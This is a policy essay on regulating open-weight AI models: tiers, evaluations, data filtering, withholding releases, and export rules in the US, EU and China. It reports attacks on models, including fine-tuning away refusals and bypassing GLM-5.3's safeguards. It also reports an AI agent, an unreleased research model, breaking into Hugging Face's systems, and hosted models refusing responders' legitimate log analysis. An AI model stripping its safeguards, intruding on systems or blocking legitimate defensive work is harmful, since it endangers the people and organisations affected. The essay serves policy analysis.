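The most informative results come from the versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, because refusals could not hide their capabilities. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models in the tests on weapons and hacking.

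These results may still understate the worst case. Thinking Machines describes only training the model to comply, which exposes skills it already has, but an attacker could also train it in new ones. OpenAI tried both with gpt-oss in 2025, and the strengthened versions still scored below its closed model o3 overall. Thinking Machines also chose the tests, the testers and the comparison models, and it reports conclusions without scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close Inkling came to adding a material risk.

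### What other developers do

Most developers of open-weight models seem to do less. In a RAND paper, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4) and apply them to 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

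A model can be harmless even if nobody has tested it properly, so the other 36 families are not necessarily dangerous. But a regulator who had to assign tiers from what developers already do would often have little evidence to use.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly finds that most technical reports on leading open-weight models contain no results for versions that testers had deliberately tampered with. It found only one exception, gpt-oss, whose developer reported harmful fine-tuning tests done before release. Inkling is now another. Stephen Casper worked on both this paper and the RAND review, so they aren't fully independent, but a developer who had published such tests could easily correct them.

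### NTIA's plan to collect evidence first

In 2024 NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It proposed that the US government take three steps to prepare for a later decision.

Officials would first collect evidence about what models can do, including through audits of closed models, which they might make compulsory. Closed models give early warning of what open-weight models may later be able to do, because open-weight models tend to catch up with them. NTIA called the time this takes the "policymaking runway", and a restriction would work best if imposed before it ran out.

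Next, officials would compare the evidence with thresholds. For each danger, even an unlikely one, they would keep a list of warning signs, a threshold for each sign and a set of possible responses. The government might track signs outside the model, such as how easily people can buy the physical materials for a weapon.

If a danger crossed its threshold, the government would act. It could require a licence before release, forbid publication of the weights, control the materials involved, or strengthen the systems under threat. NTIA thought the last two would often reduce the risk most effectively.

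The plan was stronger on procedure than on content, because NTIA left the thresholds for others to set. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025.

Some of the evidence-gathering has survived. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot had released the model but before the planned release of its weights later that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates K3 significantly below the most recent leading models at hacking. NTIA wanted this kind of early assessment, but without a threshold and a planned response, the assessment could not determine what happened next.

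MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the administration's newer safety review is voluntary and secretive, and that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, it omits the models that NTIA's plan was about.

### Could filtering the training data lower a model's tier?

A developer might prefer to make a model less dangerous rather than argue about its tier, and filtering the training data looks like the most promising way to do so.

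The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, the source of the estimate that filtering resists harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added later. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without certain biological material. A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones. Even with this check, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

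The researchers then tested the models on facts related to biological weapons, after removing questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Without a list of choices, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). The models learned some of it but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid one of the best of those defences, but it did not restore knowledge that had been filtered out.

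These results are impressive but have large limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a government or a rich criminal group could run a much longer one. The models were small and weak even for 2025. By the six-times estimate, each took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, less than a four-hundredth of the 10^25 line. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts by general reasoning, as Thinking Machines also notes. The test measured only knowledge of facts, which is part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

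The most serious limit is that a user can supply the missing information. When the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models used it well. Another defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But no combination of defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played this problem down because someone who can find the right papers could read them without a model. O'Brien has since changed his mind, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) that he already knows how to code and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments. An agent that can apply a paper is much more useful than the paper alone. He now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models and worries that his work gave "a too rosy picture"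 of it.

A regulator should therefore not assign a model a lower tier for filtering alone. It could test the filtered model after fine-tuning and with access to the relevant papers, then assign the tier based on the result. A filtered model might still qualify for a lower tier for biology under this test, but the 2025 experiment gives little reason to expect that.

The evidence is weaker still for hacking. Before publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of its training but kept the general programming tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and asked it to write working attacks. Maier reports that the released version succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both numbers, which few developers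 do. But a drop this size would change the model's tier only if the boundary between tiers fell between the two scores.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) describes tests of the released model on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had launched in June, although neither completed the hardest range. A regulator who put Mythos 5's hacking ability in the top tier would have to put K3.1 Pro's there too.

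## Would holding back the most capable open models make people safer?

A regulator with a strict top tier would have told Moonshot not to publish K3.1 Pro's weights. That would have protected people only until attackers could get a comparable model another way, and it would also have kept the model from people who defend networks. The argument over such restrictions became very public in July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

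### The industry's case against restriction

On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft organised. It had 32 signatories that day, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). A later version of the letter has more than 270. The signatories include OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which all sell access to closed models, but not Anthropic.

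Attackers already use advanced AI, so the signatories argue that defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. They expect many independent teams with a model to find and repair more weaknesses than one company could. They also argue that closed models are not safe by default, because intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. A country whose hospitals all relied on one hosted model would have a single point of failure.

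*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes an incident from the same month that fits this argument. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the response team wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the job on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

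The attacker was a closed model, and the defenders relied on an open one, GLM-5.2. Because GLM-5.2 was several months behind the leading models at the time, this case supports having good open models more than it supports publishing the strongest ones. Closed providers could also have helped, for example through the emergency mode Commey suggests for identified responders, with logs and a later review.

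The letter's economic case is that open weights let startups and universities build on models they could never afford to train, push prices down, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Prices do differ a lot. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

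A rule that covered only the top tier would preserve most of this economic benefit. The signatories themselves recommend saving the largest models for "genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised ones everywhere else. The largest open models are also hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download it but not run it. The security argument applies more directly to the strongest models, because a weak model may be little help against a strong attacker.

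### Would restriction only move the risk elsewhere?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who lose access to open models will keep using AI through foreign hosted services, unapproved tools and smuggled chips, where regulators can see less of what they do. Poorer countries would lose the most. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that advanced models need. For most of the others, downloading an open model is one of the few ways to use AI without sending their data abroad.

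Gomes's evidence comes from other kinds of restriction. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in a Gartner survey suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both cases involve products that already existed and were on sale elsewhere. If a developer never publishes a model, nobody can smuggle it unless someone steals it first. Users would more plausibly switch to a rival's open model, which would move the risk to another developer, much as he fears.

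Gomes also points out that closed models have the same weakness to fine-tuning. Researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. This is a fair concern about hosted fine-tuning, though a provider can withdraw the service if it proves too risky.

Gomes would build the rules into chips instead of restricting publication. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and check in periodically with a licensing body, and a chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its capabilities. The most capable models would run only on registered installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. This last rule would end free copying of those models, which is much of what makes a model open. Gomes therefore opposes only restrictions that come without an alternative. His own alternative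 would take years to have its full effect, because existing chips would keep working without these controls.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply to the letter on 27 July. He rejects a ban on open-weight models, says the company has never asked for one, and calls models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not address his greatest worry, which is that an authoritarian government could secretly train a stronger model and give it only to its army. He adds that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones attempting cyberattacks or biological attacks.

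He asks for tighter controls on chips and for action against industrial-scale distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends).

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily obtained materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

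In practice, Amodei's position could be stricter than "no ban" suggests. If a closed model failed a test, its developer could tighten the safeguards on its hosted service and try again. An open-weight developer can't rely on those safeguards, so it would have to remove the dangerous ability or withhold the weights. Amodei doesn't say what should happen after a failed test, but a mandatory test that could never stop a release would add little to the voluntary ones.

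He would also use tests to decide whether open weights are too risky. Tests can show what a model can do and how easily someone can strip its safeguards, but not whether hospitals will install fixes before criminals attack. His disagreement with the signatories is largely about questions like that.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders have an advantage in software because one fix can protect everyone who installs it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes a similar point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They may both be right about different victims, since a browser can update itself overnight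 but a hospital may have scanners that staff are afraid to restart.

Publishing a security fix helps attackers until users receive it, and cheap models have made that delay more dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examined fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 used the fixes to identify the flaws and produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. If a victim loaded a web page, an attacker could read their files and steal their saved passwords.

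Software defenders can respond by releasing fixes faster, which is mostly a matter of organisation. In biology there is often no equivalent fix that a laboratory could distribute to the world's population after discovering how a virus might become more dangerous. The letter's comparison with open-source software is reasonable for software but gives little reassurance about pathogens.

### How much time does withholding buy?

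Lawfare interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as suggesting that some officials think it is too late to keep hacking abilities away from attackers. That may be true of abilities that public models already have. Whether holding back the next, stronger model would help depends on how soon someone else publishes one that is equally capable.

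UK AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed public attempt to measure how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The institute also tested models on simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

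The true gap could be smaller, because the institute made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. It could also be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Other estimates are close to UK AISI's:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open models |
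|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The research group Epoch AI based its general figure on models since January 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives its figure for GLM-5.3.

In December UK AISI judged that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held", but even with a steady gap, the attacks available to everyone keep getting better. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5, the closed model it matched at hacking. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Meanwhile, closed models had improved. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero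 Energy* (2026) describes two that broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run.

These figures measure how long closed models stay ahead of open ones. Stopping an open-weight developer from publishing causes a different delay, which lasts only until another developer publishes a model that is as good. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking, in August. If Moonshot alone had held back, attackers would have waited about five weeks at most. A rule binding every developer could delay them much longer, but it would need China's agreement. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global for the same reason, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

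Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is the best real example so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the trusted defenders who got early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Anthropic considered GLM-5.3 similarly capable. The defenders clearly used the time, but they may have found far more flaws than users had repaired.

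### A worked example

Suppose the developer of Magpie, the imaginary model that found twelve flaws in a web server run by 200,000 organisations, withholds the weights but lets the server's maintainers use the model. The maintainers need one month to find and repair the flaws. Each month after that, half of the organisations that are still vulnerable install the repairs. By the time a rival publishes an equal model, five months after Magpie was finished, organisations have been installing the repairs for four months, and the number still vulnerable has halved four times, to 12,500.

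Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| What happens | Organisations vulnerable when attackers get an equal model |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes Magpie immediately | 200,000 |
| The rival publishes after five months | 12,500 |
| The rival publishes after two months | 100,000 |
| The rival publishes after five months, but only a tenth of the remaining organisations install the repairs each month | About 131,000 |
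| The rival publishes after five months, and nobody had early access to Magpie | 200,000 |

If nobody uses the delay to repair anything, withholding a model only postpones attacks. Postponement still has some value, since organisations might improve their security in other ways. Slow installation of updates also wastes most of a five-month head start, so a government that wants to hold models back should probably put at least as much effort into getting hospitals to update their software.

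The Firefox experiments suggest that once the maintainers publish their repairs, attackers may be able to use an older open model to work backwards to the twelve flaws. In the worst case, the organisations would be exposed after one month instead of five, and withholding Magpie would have delayed their exposure only for the month in which the maintainers worked in private.

Suppose a vaccine against a biological threat takes 24 months to develop and distribute. Withholding a model for five months would cover about a fifth of that time. Amodei's argument about biology is therefore a strong reason for caution, but it also suggests that one developer's restraint would achieve little unless others also held back. UK AISI measured only hacking and warns against applying its results to other abilities, so the wait for an equally capable model could be quite different in biology.

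### Who does withholding delay?

The example treats attackers as one group that gets the model on one day. Commey's paper builds a mathematical model in which different groups find substitutes at different speeds, by stealing a model, say, or by distilling one or using a foreign release. The main variables are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| λ_S | Rate at which sophisticated adversaries, such as states, find an adequate substitute | 0.95 a year (average wait 1.05 years) |
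| λ_D | The same rate for ordinary defenders | 0.70 a year (average wait 1.43 years) |
| μ | Rate at which selected defenders turn early access into working protection | 2.5 a year (average 0.4 years) |
| q_S, q_D | How much the model adds to the abilities of adversaries and defenders | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| η | Extra protection from having many independent defenders | 0.55 |
| m_O | Continuing harm from casual attackers after an unrestricted release | 0.62 |
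| I | One-time cost of being unable to recall the weights | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 with minimal restrictions |

If the developer withholds the model, the chance that a member of a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). At the starting values, this chance after one year is 39% for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders, so publication would give new access to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated adversaries. Commey proves that, after discounting later years, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

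Holding models back does more to limit casual attackers. They have hardly any route to a substitute, so publication gives them nearly all of the new ability. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still deter some of them. When Commey adds up the benefits and harms at the starting values, giving defenders early access and publishing later ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Permanent control ranks third and publication with minimal restrictions last.

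The ranking is sensitive to the model's input values. Across 2,048 combinations of these values, immediate publication with safeguards ranks first in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Narrower ranges of values reduce permanent control's share to 7.7%, and wider ones raise it to 32.3%. Commey chose all of these values for illustration, so the percentages don't measure how likely each policy is to be right. The model is more useful as a list of what a regulator would have to measure, such as how long a hospital takes to protect itself once it has access.

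It also assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently. But when Z.ai publishes a model, both groups can download it on the same day, although they may not have equal computing power or skill. If most adversaries are waiting for the next public release, they gain no head start over defenders, and Commey's main argument against withholding is much weaker. The argument applies better to a state that can steal a model or train its own.

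The same paper gives a formula for the chance that early access works, meaning that a selected defender has protection in place before a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute. If the developer never publishes, the chance is μ/(μ + λ_S), where μ is the yearly rate at which protection is put in place and λ_S is the yearly rate at which substitutes are found. Suppose protection takes three months on average (μ = 4) and a substitute takes five (λ_S = 2.4). The chance is then 62.5% rather than 100%, because both times vary around their averages. For defenders who need nine months on average, it drops to 36%.

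### Who profits from restriction?

Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting to restrict open-weight models to protect its business, which does face competition from them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that brought the company more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected Washington to act on a similar motive by blacklisting some Chinese technology companies to protect investment in America's leading models.

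Amodei answers that he opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, the measure that would help Anthropic most directly. Such a ban would shield US AI companies from competition, he writes, "but that has never been my goal". This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he wants a ban, but it is less complete for his other proposals. Controls on chips and distillation would slow down the Chinese developers that undercut Anthropic's prices, and mandatory tests would probably be harder for an open-weight model to pass. He defends those measures on grounds of national security and safety, and they could serve both those aims and Anthropic's commercial interests.

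The companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to promote the letter, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Commey describes how each kind of business can push policy too far in its own favor. A company that sells hosted access keeps its subscription revenue whether or not withholding the weights protects anyone. A company that publishes weights can win users and undercut a competitor while misuse harms other people.

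A regulator can deal with this by relying where possible on evidence from people who sell neither kind of model. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and never got past those of Anthropic's protected models, but they work for Anthropic and were testing a competitor's product against their employer's. UK AISI, which sells no models, found that K3.1 Pro refused none of its hacking tasks.

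## What have governments done, and can release rules be enforced?

By December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. China had drafted such a requirement but planned to permit most open releases automatically. American and Chinese officials had also written export rules for powerful models, and both sets were stricter about sending a model to one foreign customer than about releasing it publicly.

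### The United States

The US government has come closest to licensing model weights with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Future of Life Institute's threshold. According to the law firm King & Spalding, exporting such a model's weights to any country would have required a licence, and the rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology. Another firm, Perkins Coie, notes that the rule did not control open-weight models. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a bank in Zurich, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

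The rule also limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that the rule gave those countries a reason to turn to open models, which were exempt from its controls once their weights were public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction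 is hard to sustain while similar models are available elsewhere. The restriction may still have helped the government secure the added safeguards. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that Washington had no legal tool for controlling model weights. That seems right for published weights, but the June order did restrict access to closed models.

The administration's general policy is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework for reviewing these models was ready by 3 August, but the White House did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said it would focus on the leading products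 of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as covering open models by US companies, and says the White House had no plans to release the text.

In August, supporters could defend the exemption by arguing that open models were less capable than the best American ones. By November, K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, matched Mythos 5 at hacking. An exemption for every open-weight model, regardless of capability, would cover models like K3.1 Pro.

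Officials have also discussed much harsher measures against Chinese models. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the administration reportedly considered adding the company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) contrasts this talk with what Congress had enacted by September, which affected only the government's own purchasing. The annual defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

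### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing in force to a tiered rule for open-weight models. Since August 2025 it has required developers who put a new general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer who publishes the weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements.

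That relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply whether the weights are open or closed. The developer runs the tests and can publish without waiting for approval, so the duties do not amount to a licence.

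Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that makes large users negotiate separate terms does not count as free and open-source. Sharma reports that Kimi K3's licence has such a clause for large hosting businesses, so Moonshot would probably not qualify for the open-source exemption even if K3 were below the systemic-risk threshold. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so most outsiders who do it have no duties under this part of the law.

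Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would do little about weights that people have already downloaded. Brookings notes that the EU has deferred the Act's "high-risk" obligations by 16 months. These obligations cover sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, and the delay does not suspend the duties on general-purpose models.

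### China

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to Cheung and Wang, commerce ministry officials at these meetings raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

The export-control draft that followed on 16 October was milder. Besides its provisions on malicious code and software flaws, it would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, notes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, although the draft names no models. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained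 on sensitive national data, and of AI agents for defence and critical infrastructure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a researcher who describes this as a distinction between "core" models, which may not be exported, and "important" ones, which need permission. This resembles Chen Bing's tiers, except that future open-source releases could get automatic licences, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

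The American rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft treat the same acts in similar ways:

| What the developer does | US Diffusion Rule (withdrawn) | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website or app | Outside the control on weights | Outside the controls |
| Sends the weights of a very large closed model to one foreign company | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | No licence needed | Automatic licence, unless a ban applies |

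If the only aim were to prevent misuse, this distinction would be backwards, because one foreign company under contract is easier to supervise than everyone on the internet. It makes more sense if the government also wants to keep valuable technology from rivals while domestic developers keep winning users abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that the distinction could let companies such as DeepSeek continue expanding internationally while Beijing watches sensitive transfers more closely.

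By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the interim registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could carry on their commercial work "as usual". Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the interim rules evidently did not prevent the release of a model with very strong hacking skills.

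The registration may still matter later, because it gives officials a record of what companies plan to release, and they could tighten the system by making automatic permits discretionary. As Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Beijing is not stopping the outflow but "is making clear that it can". Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December.

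### Where can a rule be enforced?

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". If a government wants to keep Magpie, an imaginary model that finds and exploits software flaws, from spreading, five places seem worth checking: the developer, the site that hosts the model's files, the cloud company that runs it, the business that uses it, and the person with a copy at home.

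Before publication, officials deal with only one company. If Magpie's developer is in their country, they can examine its evidence, forbid the release and back the order with fines or prosecution. Anthropic's response to the June letter shows how quickly this can work while a company still holds its weights. The same letter would achieve much less a day after publication. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights a day early, so an official who had planned to intervene on the announced date would have been too late. A release rule therefore needs a compulsory notice period, during which the developer may not publish.

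In the United States, such a rule might also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections either way. These protections would presumably make refusals slower and harder to justify, so Congress would have to allow time for them when it sets the notice period.

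If the developer is abroad, the hosting site may be the first company a government can reach. Hugging Face is American, so US law could make it remove a Chinese model. The site would then have to find the copies. It can recognise identical files by their digital fingerprints, but any fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. Cheung and Wang note that Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Officials would have to decide whether a ban on one model covered everything built from it. Foreign sites could still host the files.

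A government could instead let the site keep the files but require it to check who downloads them. An article in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy open access, do little about misuse at home and probably stifle domestic innovation. This is a strong objection to checking downloads of every model. A top tier with vetted downloads would deliberately give up open access for a few models, so the question there is whether the danger justifies the loss.

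Cloud companies are a promising place for controls because the largest models are too big for most people's computers. Two trillion weights stored at half a byte each take up a terabyte, more than 30 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Anyone without enough specialised chips has to rent them or use someone else's service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act against misuse. A company that serves Magpie can monitor requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can.

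A cloud company that only rents out machines knows less about what its customers are running. The customer can load any file, and the provider may not be able to tell Magpie from a weather simulation without inspecting private data. The US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report certain foreign customers who train powerful models, but the rule never took effect. It would also have missed people who only run a model that somebody else trained. People could get around any such rule by using foreign clouds or stolen accounts. Such a rule also wouldn't cover small models, including the specialised biology tools that fit on a personal computer.

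Business users are easy to find and have a lot to lose. Governments can forbid their own departments and contractors to use a model, as Congress has done with DeepSeek at the Pentagon. Sharma doubts that a full ban on downloads would be lawful in the United States, and favours listing models that government buyers must avoid and inspecting both open and closed models. Purchasing rules can protect government data and reduce dependence on a foreign supplier, but they do little against ransomware gangs, which aren't government contractors.

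Once Magpie is on a private drive, the law can punish someone for using it in an attack but can do little to prevent the attack. A terabyte fits on a portable disk. Making possession illegal would give police another charge to bring after they had caught an attacker, but it would also make offenders of a great many researchers and hobbyists.

For a model small enough to run at home, enforcement depends almost entirely on the developer. If a country fails to act before a very large model is published, it can still restrict heavy use through cloud companies, at least for a few years, until ordinary hardware improves or someone compresses the model.

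### Whom does a national tier bind?

The strongest controls apply before a model is published, and a government can use them only on developers it has power over. *Where the Weight Lies*, by Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), examines whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. For a single country, the answer depends heavily on where the best open models come from.

Suppose the strongest Chinese open model scores 80 out of 100 on a hacking test, and the strongest American one scores 60. The United States then forbids its developers to publish any model that scores above 70. Attackers everywhere can still download the Chinese model, so the rule limits their choice of models without reducing what they can do. If China adopted the same limit, that could prevent the release of the next model, which might score 90, but the one that scores 80 would remain available. If only China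 adopted the limit, an American developer could eventually publish a model that scores 90 instead.

As of December 2026, the open models that have worried security researchers most, K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, come from Chinese companies. So a strict American tier would currently stop few releases that matter, and China's government has the most power to hold back dangerous open weights. An American tier could quickly become important if a US company published one of its best models, so the case for preparing one does not depend on who leads today.

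The EU applies the AI Act to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. A foreign developer with no European office or customers could ignore a fine. But many developers who give weights away also sell hosted access to the same models. According to Sharma, Moonshot's revenue from paid access reportedly tripled after it released K3. A company in that position might well accept European tests to keep its European customers. The EU would have less leverage over a developer that earned most of its income in its home market, and none over an anonymous group that published a stolen model.

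A national tier thus binds those who publish under that nation's law, and to a lesser extent those who want to sell there.

### Countries that build on other people's models

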